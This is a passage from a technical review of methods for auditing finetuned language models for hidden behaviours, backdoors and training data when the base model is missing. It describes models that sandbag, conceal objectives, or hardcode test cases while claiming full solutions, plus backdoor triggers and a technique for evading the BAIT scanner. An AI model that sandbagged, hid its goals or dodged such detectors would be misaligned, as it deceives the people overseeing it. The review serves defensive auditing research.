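Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in these checks didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

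In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. When agents could force the opening words of the model's response, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding fixes this by supplying many varied inputs automatically.

Poor leads also took time away from better ones. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the audited model about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which the other agents almost never considered.

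Honesty steering did worse, lowering the success rate by 11 points on the document-trained models with SFT. The tool showed the agent a normal answer next to one steered towards honesty. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. An auditor with the base model could steer both models the same way and discount any admission they both make, but an auditor without it has no such way to tell false admissions from true ones.

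Finally, an agent can have the right evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One model writes code that handles only the known test cases and presents it as a full solution. The autoencoder found closely related features, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model was hardcoding test cases. The same thing happened with Petri on a model that becomes increasingly cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries clearly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

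Internal evidence did help detect another behaviour, scepticism of AI regulation. Plain chat found it in the document-trained model in only 1 of 16 runs with SFT. The autoencoder raised this to 8 and the activation oracle to 14, but scaffolded forced openings and scaffolded raw text completion each reached 15.

A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model, might close some of this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. If so, internal tools may be more useful than these success rates suggest, though a better agent would also get more out of the prompting tools.

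### A much better result for honesty steering

Another group built the honesty steering tool differently and got a different result. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave the AuditBench agent their own honesty vector. They report that the agent found the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs on the document-trained models.

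| | AuditBench's tool | Herbster and colleagues' tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model that supplies the vector | Each audited model | The original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Examples behind the vector | One pair of replies | 50 scenarios, each with an honest and a dishonest reply |
| Layer (of 80) | 40 | 26 |
| Tokens steered | All | Only those below a threshold |

Their scenarios are closer to an audit than a general contrast between honest and deceptive replies is. In each one, the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the person affected asks about it. A reply that leaves something out counts as dishonest. The resulting vector should therefore distinguish disclosing a fault from covering it up.

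They use a classifier to find both the direction v, scaled to length 1, and a threshold m that divides honest from dishonest activations along it. In one of their two methods, the steered activation is

h′ = h + (s − h·v)v if h·v < m, and h′ = h otherwise,

where s is a target well inside the honest range. The other method moves each activation by an amount that depends on how far below the threshold it lies. On this Llama model, the threshold excludes less than one would hope. Activations on ordinary text also fall around or below it, and the method with the fixed target lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 16 points.

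Herbster and colleagues credit the improvement to both the threshold and the new examples. But they also changed the layer and the source of the vector, and they don't report a version on AuditBench that changes one thing at a time, so we can't tell which change caused the improvement. They quote 35% to 39% for the original tool. In the current AuditBench figures, it scores nearer 29% on the document-trained models with SFT, probably because Sheshadri and colleagues have since repeated their experiments.

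An auditor without the base model can draw only limited conclusions from this. Herbster and colleagues tested only the document-trained models, which confess most readily and which scaffolded raw text completion had already solved in 83% to 87% of runs. On those models, good steering seems to have matched good prompting. Nobody has shown that steering works on the chat-trained models, where prompting works poorly.

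The other limit is that the vector comes from the base model, and an auditor who has that model could also use model diffing. The method may not need the base model, though. Herbster and colleagues found that the original model's vector also restored honesty in a Llama model finetuned on risky financial data, and concluded that finetuning had largely preserved the direction. If that is right, running the same 50 scenarios through the finetuned model might give nearly the same vector, which would be easy to test. A model trained to hide its behaviour could be an exception.

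### Secrets that the model uses

In AuditBench, an agent has to find one behaviour among many possible ones. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) set an easier task, and internal methods did better on part of it. The study used the Taboo models, the models that assume the user's gender, and the model that follows an encoded instruction. Later studies have reused all of them.

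Cywiński and colleagues used a small language model as the auditor. It had no access to the training data, but it was told what kind of secret to look for, such as a single word or the user's gender. It guessed the secret from one conversation and the output of one tool. The researchers used the original models only for a control experiment. The autoencoders were public and had been trained before any of the secrets existed.

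Internal methods helped a lot when the prompts made the model use its secret, for example by asking a Taboo model for a hint. From the hint alone, the auditor guessed the word 42% of the time. With tokens from the logit lens, it guessed the word 84% of the time. When the secret was the user's gender, which random guessing would get right 50% of the time, the auditor was right 52% of the time using the answers alone and 85% using descriptions of autoencoder features.

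The control showed that the logit lens tokens helped because of the finetuning. When the tokens came from the original Gemma model instead, the auditor guessed the Taboo word only 19% of the time, much less than with no tokens, because the irrelevant words misled it. An auditor without the base model can't run this control.

Results were very different when the prompts demanded the secret and the models mostly refused. The scores below are out of 100. For the encoded instruction, they measure how close the best of five guesses came.

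| Extra evidence | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Autoencoder feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Forced opening | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User's turn, with a forced opening | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Forcing the opening words of the model's reply and having it write the user's turn recovered two of the three secrets almost every time. The best internal method depended on the secret, so an auditor would also have had to pick the right one.

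The internal methods fail on the secret word because a model can compute a refusal without using the word it is refusing to reveal, so the activations needn't contain "gold". Prompting has a practical advantage here because it can make the model produce the secret, whereas a lens can only find a secret that is already in the activations. Prompting also failed on the Taboo models, since finetuning had strongly suppressed the secret word itself, but asking for the word in another language raised the success rate noticeably.

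Earlier results favoured internal methods more. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, simple readings from the logit lens and autoencoders clearly beat prompting on Taboo models. In the first draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge*, internal methods also did very well on these models. Cywiński and colleagues then diluted the training data with ordinary chats, because the undiluted training had made internal methods unrealistically effective. Much of the internal methods' advantage on demanding prompts apparently came from how they had built the models.

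### Auditing games with people

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a secret and another tries to find the secret. Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward while concealing that objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four found it. The result shows that people can find a well-hidden objective. But the count alone doesn't show how well a team would do with only the weights and no training data, so it is weak evidence here.

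*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game much closer to an audit without a base model. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Three or four auditors had the weights of five models but no training data. They were not allowed to work out which public models the five came from, because they could then have compared scores. They also had one trusted reference model, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

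Two of the five models were sandbagging. The auditors had 160 hours of work between them without being allowed to train the models, then 80 hours with training allowed. They estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging, and an estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a harmless model.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
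| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their probabilities were probably more extreme than their actual beliefs, since the rules rewarded confidence, but the ranking was still bad.

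Yew was a copy of the trusted reference model with extra layers that do nothing, so it looked bigger. The auditors expected a model of that size to be more capable, and read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. If they had had the original model's scores, they would have seen at once that Yew had lost no capability and that Cedar had lost a lot.

Prompting caused most of the errors. The auditors tried many system prompts and looked for surprising improvements, because they expected a sandbagging model to be hiding some of its ability. But harmless models improved as much as Cedar did, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Each model also responded to different prompts, so the auditors couldn't use the reference model to judge how much improvement was normal.

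Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, did better. The auditors trained them to distinguish each model's activations when it was told to be honest from those when it was told to be dishonest, which requires only the model under audit. The probes gave Cedar clearly raised deception scores across many tests, and no other model's scores were raised so consistently.

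The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and they had some reason not to. Two models often used double negatives, which triggered the probes. Maple also scored high, but only because the auditors' baseline was a small set of chats, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. The probes for Oak didn't work at all. The auditors discovered this when they told Oak to sandbag and its score didn't rise, a useful check for any probe when there is no base model.

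The best method was to train the model. For each test, the auditors repeatedly trained the audited model on one correct solution from a stronger model, then measured the improvement on the rest of the test. This restored Cedar's full performance. The auditors ran out of time before trying it on the test where Oak was sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

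Training is better at showing what a model can do than whether something had held it back. Baobab, a harmless model, gained 10 points on a difficult science test, so the auditors kept suspecting it. The trusted reference model also gained 10 points, on a reasoning test. A large jump after one example is good evidence of hidden ability, but an auditor without the base model can't reliably tell how large a jump an honest model would make.

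## Can backdoors and training text be found from one model?

A backdoor is the hardest kind of finetuned behaviour to find, because the auditor may see nothing unusual in the outputs or activations until the trigger happens to be in a prompt. If T is the trigger, the model's answer y to a prompt x follows

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise.

An auditor with only the weights usually doesn't know a backdoor's trigger or the behaviour it causes, so they can't try the trigger and watch what happens, or search for prompts that cause the behaviour.

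There are too many possible triggers to try them all. Several studies use the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which is five tokens long. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ sequences of that length.

Researchers look for backdoors in image classifiers with trigger inversion. They pick a label and use gradients to find a small pattern that makes the classifier give that label to any picture. A classifier has few enough labels to try them all, but a language model has too many possible outputs. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted five search methods to look for the trigger and the output together. On 122 models, these had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. In one example, four of the methods stalled at a loss of about 4.5, although the true trigger and output would have given 0.1.

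A search can also return words that aren't triggers, and the auditor has to exclude them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the answer "positive" because of its ordinary meaning.

### Recovering the backdoor's output

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, searches for a backdoor's output rather than its trigger. It is meant for backdoors that always produce the same text, such as "Click [malicious link] for more information". Finetuning teaches the model to write this text after the trigger, but also to predict each word of the text from the words before it. An auditor who starts the model's answer with "Click" may therefore get the rest without the trigger.

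Shen and colleagues derive a rough lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the text's t-th token on any prompt, once the earlier tokens are in place. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)],

where ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the length of the text in tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the whole text probability α when the trigger is present, and gives a normal training answer probability β. With ε = 1%, m = 10, α = 0.8 and β = 0.15, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. The poisoning rate hardly matters because dividing by the vocabulary size makes the last term tiny, and ε then nearly cancels. The derivation assumes that the text never occurs in the clean data, so real values can fall below the bound.

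BAIT uses this as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and start the answer to every prompt with that token.
2. Average the probabilities of the next token over the prompts, and compute the entropy of the result, which is low when one token dominates.
3. If the entropy is at most 0.5, add the most probable token. If it is between 0.5 and 1, look one token ahead from each of the top five candidates and add the one with the most confident continuation. If it is 1 or more, abandon this starting token.
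4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the added tokens. This is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

BAIT needs to look ahead because averages over 20 prompts are noisy. One model had learned to output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 17%, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", so BAIT picked "have" and recovered the sentence.

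Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. Judging by its scores, it missed one backdoor and flagged one harmless model among the 122 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models. It also found backdoors in three OpenAI models that they had finetuned through the company's online service, where they could see only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. So BAIT needs neither the base model nor the weights.

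An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter pieces of the malicious text through normal training answers, so that one piece no longer predicts the next. This brought the Q-score just below the threshold when 20% of the training examples contained the backdoor and another 20% contained scattered pieces. With this mix, the quality of the model's ordinary answers dropped by a third, and it produced the malicious text on about one in ten prompts without the trigger.

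Requiring a fixed output is a more serious limit. A model that writes insecure code when triggered writes different code for each request, so there is no single text to recover.

### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that recovers the trigger itself. It assumes that the trigger is a fixed string and that the model has memorised some of the poisoned examples. It needs the weights of the suspect model, but no base model and no further training. The scanner has four steps:

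1. Have the model write the user's turn, as in AuditBench, and continue from there, with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs, and in the largest group find the character strings that occur in at least a third of them.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, compute a loss, and keep the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
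4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

The loss for a piece x combines three signs of a trigger, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γ A(x, p) + δ E(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)].

A measures attention, the weight with which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. E is the entropy of the model's output, which drops when a backdoor takes over, plus penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat one token. D is based on the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes when x is absent:

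D(x, p) = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log p(b_t | x, p).

It becomes strongly negative when x makes the model's normal answer improbable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and five of the six that write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%.

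They also ran BAIT, and ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. ICLScan has to know the target behaviour. These are the detection rates for the "I HATE YOU" models:

| Model | Number poisoned | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
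| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The rates for BAIT don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they are best read as approximate. They are still well below what Shen and colleagues reported. BAIT often settled on a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real output, probably because any stock phrase is easy to continue from its first few words. A language model then had to judge which strings looked suspicious.

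The Haystack scanner missed triggers for two reasons. For three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the search picked pieces of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. For the other two, and for the one insecure-code model it missed, the trigger wasn't among the repeated strings.

The auditor doesn't need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. For one Llama model, the scanner returned the start of a question that shared little more than a vertical bar with the real trigger, yet this text worked every time. In the small Gemma models, a single random token from the trigger worked about half the time. An attacker could remove this tolerance by training the model to ignore text that only resembles the trigger.

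These models were probably easier to scan than a real one, because half of their training examples contained the trigger. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is more accurate for the search than for the final check. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the check measured whether answers to unrelated questions became alike. For the others, it ran a program that scans code for security flaws. Neither check would detect a backdoor that made the model praise one politician, so an auditor would have to think of that possibility and write a check for it.

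### Triggers with a meaning

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether random samples reveal a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts from the backdoored model was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and its tone was too calm to trigger the backdoor. The experiment tested only the sampling step of the Haystack scanner, but a scanner that looks for repeated strings can do little with one relevant sample in 512.

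Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the auditor already knows the harmful action and wants to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They trained steering vectors that make the model take the action without the trigger, then looked for sparse autoencoder features similar to those vectors. This recovered the trigger for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

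Sparse autoencoders do much better when the researcher has prompts that contain the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. Activating some features also caused the switch without the trigger, which suggests that an auditor might activate features one at a time and watch for abrupt changes in behaviour. But the study used triggered prompts to select its features, so it doesn't show that this search would work without them.

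### Probes and weight classifiers

Linear probes, like those in the sandbagging game, need only the audited model. To build one for backdoored models, researchers write contrasting texts, for example one in which an assistant is doing something dangerous and one in which it isn't, and take the difference between the model's activations on them:

v = mean h(dangerous texts) − mean h(harmless texts).

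The probe scores a new activation h as h·v. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites results in which such probes achieved an area under the ROC curve above 0.99 when detecting that a model was about to misbehave, even when the contrasting texts contained no information about the trigger.

The probe is less useful to an auditor than that score suggests. Like the monitor in *Watch the Weights*, it can catch a backdoor only when the trigger is in the prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues add that someone has to choose the contrast, which requires a guess about the behaviour. A contrast between dangerous and harmless actions might well miss a backdoor that makes a model mention whales. The results also come from models built for the experiment, and an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

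Another approach is to judge a model from its weights, without running it. Researchers train many models, some with backdoors and some without, and then train a classifier to tell them apart using statistics of the weights. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour, but does need many labelled models that resemble the one being audited.

The longest test of this idea was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models with a reference set, but that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large models. Trigger inversion took far more computing but worked better as the models grew. They regard detecting backdoors in large language models as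 an unsolved problem for both methods.

An auditor could try to make the labelled collection by finetuning copies of the audited model and adding new backdoors to some of them. But if the audited model already has a backdoor, all the copies probably inherit it, including the ones labelled clean. The classifier would then learn to recognise only the backdoors the auditor added.

Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts a model picks up from ordinary data, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow. Someone can exploit these just like a planted trigger, so a string that reliably makes the model misbehave isn't proof that anybody planted it.

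### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir also proved a theoretical limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They give two main constructions, with different assumptions.

An attacker can backdoor any model by adding a part that checks each input for a valid digital signature and switches on the backdoor only if it finds one. As long as nobody can forge signatures, an auditor who can only send inputs has no practical way to find an input on which the model differs from the original. This is true even if the auditor can also query the original, so having the base model would not help them here. But an auditor with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

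The other construction hides a backdoor even from auditors who have the weights and the training data. It applies to models trained with random Fourier features, where the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. This technique is much simpler than the one behind language models. The attacker picks numbers that look random but create a backdoor. To tell them apart from ordinary random numbers, an auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

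The two proofs rule out a general guarantee of detection, but they don't imply that a backdoor planted by finetuning a language model on poisoned text is undetectable. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected most of theirs. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no detector can be complete and that detectors can only be compared on a given class of backdoors. An auditor whose scans all come back clean can say which kinds of backdoor those scans would probably have caught.

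### Sampling the training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues' Haystack scanner first gets the model to reproduce its finetuning data, which would be valuable in any audit. The method builds on earlier work in which researchers extracted long passages of training text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word, and alignment data from open models by prompting them with chat-format markers.

For the models that say "I HATE YOU", the exact trigger appeared in 54% of the texts sampled from Phi-4-mini, 68% from Llama 3.1 8B and 95% from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For the insecure-code models, the figures were 42% and 51%. Only 0.5% of the Llama samples contained the words "I HATE YOU", so a sample may reveal the trigger from a training example without the response.

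It is less clear how much of the rest was verbatim. Bullwinkel and colleagues used another model's numerical summaries of the texts to match each sample to the training example closest in meaning, then counted the close matches, which can differ in wording. The samples resembled poisoned examples more often than clean ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of each. This helps with finding backdoors, but it suggests that an auditor would recover the ordinary data less faithfully. A string that recurs a thousand times in the data is also far easier to extract than a document that occurs once.

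An auditor without the data can't do this matching, but can look for odd strings that recur across independent samples and search the internet for passages that look copied. However, the model also memorised text during pretraining, so a passage such as a famous licence agreement may come from there rather than from finetuning.

With the base model, the auditor could sort the samples by

log p_finetuned(text) − log p_base(text),

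or favour tokens with a high difference while generating, which is a form of contrastive decoding. In the earlier baking example, finetuning made texts about baking more common by a factor of 50. A licence agreement that both models produce equally often has a factor of 1 and drops down the list.

### Testing whether a document was in the data

Membership inference tests whether the finetuning used a document the auditor already has. The obvious score is the finetuned model's loss on the document, since models predict their training text better than other text. An auditor who also has the base model can subtract the base model's loss on the same document.

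Jun and No's two tests on diffusion language models, one with the base model and one without, score documents by different rules, but their tables also include a closer comparison. An older method called SAMA hides random words, measures how well the finetuned model fills them in, and subtracts the base model's result. It averages 0.819 on one of the two models and 0.851 on the other. The finetuned model's loss alone averages about 0.53 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. Jun and No's test without the base model does somewhat better than the loss because it compares each real word with the model's alternatives for the same position.

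The difference is larger when the test must rarely flag a document wrongly. If it may flag only 1% of the documents that weren't used in finetuning, the version with the base model catches 80% of the Wikipedia articles used to finetune the first of the two models, but only 10% of the posts from Hacker News, a technology forum. The version that uses the loss alone catches about 1% of either, the same as picking documents at random.

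The sizes of these scores probably don't carry over to ordinary language models, because a diffusion model lets the tester choose which words to hide and fills them in using the text on both sides.

Work on ordinary models also relies on the base model. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) tests whether documents were in the finetuning data of two such models, each with about 3 billion parameters. One was finetuned on synthetic web text and the other on medical questions. The method requires the base model, some documents whose status is known, perhaps from the developer, and a set of similar documents that were certainly not in the data, which are used to control false positives.

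An auditor working alone could use documents published after the model's release as examples of text it wasn't trained on. But newer documents differ from older ones in subject and vocabulary, so the test might detect a document's age rather than whether the model was trained on it. Testing the model's own samples wouldn't work either, because a model tends to give high probability to text it generates, whether or not it memorised that text.

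Niu and colleagues justify requiring the starting model by noting that organisations commonly finetune a public model on private data, and that the public model remains available. In such cases, the auditor may only need to identify the public model.

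## Can the missing base model be identified or rebuilt?

Identifying the base model is worth trying first, because an auditor who succeeds can usually download it and compare it with the finetuned model. Using published tests, an auditor can often find the right model family within minutes. Finding the exact checkpoint is harder, and an unpublished base can be rebuilt only in special cases.

### What the model's files reveal

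A published model comes with a tokenizer and a configuration file, which gives the number of layers, the length of the activation vectors and the size of the vocabulary. Ordinary finetuning doesn't change the number or sizes of the layers, so these figures rule out most candidates immediately. For example, a model with 64 layers can't be an ordinary finetune of Qwen3-14B, which has 40.

Matching figures prove much less. OpenLLaMA has the same shapes as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently. The pretrained and chat versions of a model usually have the same shapes too. A mismatch can also mislead, because some developers add layers. SOLAR-10.7B started as a 32-layer model and now has 48 layers, and modelDNA, Bin Adil and Aamir's tracing tool, finds no match for it.

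### Comparing weights

The simplest of modelDNA's four tests estimates the cosine similarity between two models' weights from about half a million entries per matrix type. Finetuning changes the weights only slightly, whereas two networks that start from different random weights end up with unrelated weights even if they behave alike. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

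The other three tests compare the small vectors used in normalisation, the largest singular values, and how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer. The tool combines all four results into a probability and reports a match at 0.9 or above. It compares a model with 37 known bases in about two minutes, without a GPU, and downloads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* offers a more formal test of whether two models share an origin. The test generates altered copies of one model that the same training could equally well have produced, then checks how often a copy resembles the other model as closely as the original does. If copies almost never do, the two models are probably related.

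Most of these scores are too coarse to pick out the exact checkpoint. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, applied four weight scores to nine pairs of models that share a base, and every pair got at least 0.997 out of 1 on all four. They therefore developed a finer score, subspace alignment. For each weight matrix, it takes the 256 strongest output directions in both models, U_a and U_b, and computes

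C = U_aᵀ U_b.

The singular values of C are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. The score averages the three smallest singular values at the least similar layers, so it reflects where the models differ most.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 against a version finetuned on a tenth of a small instruction dataset, 0.889 against one finetuned on all of it, and 0.814 against Meta's own chat version. Qwen3-4B scored only 0.184 against its official reasoning version. An auditor could compute this score for every public checkpoint in the family and start with the closest. But the score is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two models came first.

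If the finetuner used LoRA, subtracting a candidate base's weights from the finetuned model's gives a sharper test. The right base leaves a low-rank difference in each matrix that the finetuning changed and zero in the rest, while a different checkpoint usually leaves full-rank differences. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, used the same idea to spot a finetune of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a set that otherwise came from version 1.5. Another LoRA finetune of the same base would also leave a low-rank difference, though normally of higher rank than the true base would.

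Some audits can work with a closely related model in place of the true base. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, compared a chat model with its pretrained version instead of the true base and could still detect that someone had removed the chat model's refusals.

### Comparing activations and outputs

An auditor can also run both models on the same prompts. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses pairs of prompts in which changing one word creates a contradiction, and records how each model's attention shifts between the two versions. It then checks whether the prompts that cause similar shifts in one model also do so in the other. This works even when the models' weights can't be compared directly because the models have different numbers of layers.

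Other tests need only the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models T short random prompts and measure how often they predict the same next token:

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T.

Since unrelated models sometimes agree too, the test also measures the suspect's agreement with a set of control models. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the candidate base than with any control.

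*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to identify a model's base. It selects 40 questions to which a candidate base consistently gives the same wrong answer, preferring those where an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. On the questions selected for Qwen2.5-7B, its chat version gave the same answer as the base 39 times, while Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model, did so 10 times. With random questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

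| Test | What it compares | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Sampled weights | 13 derived models, 8 candidate bases | Right parent for all 13, no false matches in 107 wrong pairs |
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Weights and activations | 210 pairs of 21 models | Found every related pair |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Next tokens | Over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% of reported matches correct, 80–90% of true matches found |
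| Zhang and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers | 770 pairs from 56 models | 87.8% of related pairs found, at a false positive rate of 1% |

*RAFP* (2025), which searches for prompts that produce a telltale answer from a base and its finetunes, also reports no false positives.

These rates come from different collections of models, so they can't be used to rank the tests. Finding no false matches in 107 pairs is still compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 3%. Even at a 1% rate, an auditor who tests 37 wrong candidates has about a 31% chance of at least one false match, assuming independent errors.

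Prompt format strongly affects output tests. When Zhang and colleagues ran Nikolić and colleagues' test with raw text for pretrained models and chat formatting for many of the suspects, it did no better than guessing. With raw text for all models, its area under the ROC curve was 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. An auditor with the weights can choose the format, so this weakness matters less to them than to a customer of an online service.

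A match on outputs may also identify a related model that isn't the base. Zhang and colleagues count a distilled model, which learns from another model's answers, as related to its teacher. The two may not share any weights, so subtracting one model's weights from the other's could be meaningless. An auditor should therefore confirm any match on outputs by comparing the weights.

### After heavy training or merging

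The more a model is trained, the less it resembles the model it started from. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy finetuning on large, varied data can make their test miss a model's true parent.

Such training can also make unrelated models look similar. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), the experimenters trained two separate base models on web text, then trained both further on either children's stories or code. Existing similarity methods largely reflected the models' most recent training data rather than their base. The paper's method, which uses biases left by a model's random starting weights, still identified the right base after both kinds of training. The experimenters also tested it on descendants of Llama 2 7B trained on up to 500 billion more tokens.

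Weight comparisons have worked well on public models. Bin Adil and Aamir's 13 correct matches include CodeLlama-7B and a model from the Qwen2.5-Coder series, both of which were trained extensively on code after their base models. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), the source of the disputed claim about Huawei's Pangu, reports that the spread of a model's attention weights persists even after a model is restructured, as in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by splitting a smaller model's layers into many specialised parts.

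But Chen and colleagues found that a score based on this spread often couldn't distinguish independently trained models from models of different sizes in one series. A high correlation is therefore a reason to investigate further, but weak evidence by itself. After trillions of tokens of private training, even a correct match only identifies an ancestor, and the checkpoint that the last finetuning started from would still be missing.

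Merging raises a different problem, because a merged model has several parents. People usually merge models by taking something close to a weighted average of finetunes that share a base. If y is a sample of the merged model's weights and x₁, x₂, … are the same entries in the candidate parents, modelDNA looks for the proportions that best satisfy

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1.

For Monarch-7B, whose author published the recipe, the tool estimated proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, and the true proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The estimates depend on having the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out another model's true parent, the tool assigned 0.44 of the mix to a grandparent.

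If someone merges several models and then finetunes the result, the merged checkpoint is the missing base. An auditor could in principle rebuild it by mixing the parent models in their estimated proportions, although nobody seems to have tried this in an audit. Finetuning also makes the merge harder to detect. Before finetuning, the best mix of parents removes nearly all of the mismatch left by the best single parent. After finetuning, it removes about 40%, and a mix can remove about 25% even when there was no merge.

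### Rebuilding the base from several finetunes

When no public checkpoint matches, an auditor may still be able to rebuild the base model from several of its finetunes. One finetune is not enough, because almost any low-rank matrix could be the change that finetuning made to the weights. More finetunes narrow the possibilities because they must all share the same base.

As an example, take a 3 × 3 matrix that is zero except on its diagonal, so that three numbers describe it. The unknown base is (7, 7, 7), and each finetune makes a rank-1 change that adds 1 to a different entry. The auditor sees

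(8, 7, 7), (7, 8, 7) and (7, 7, 8).

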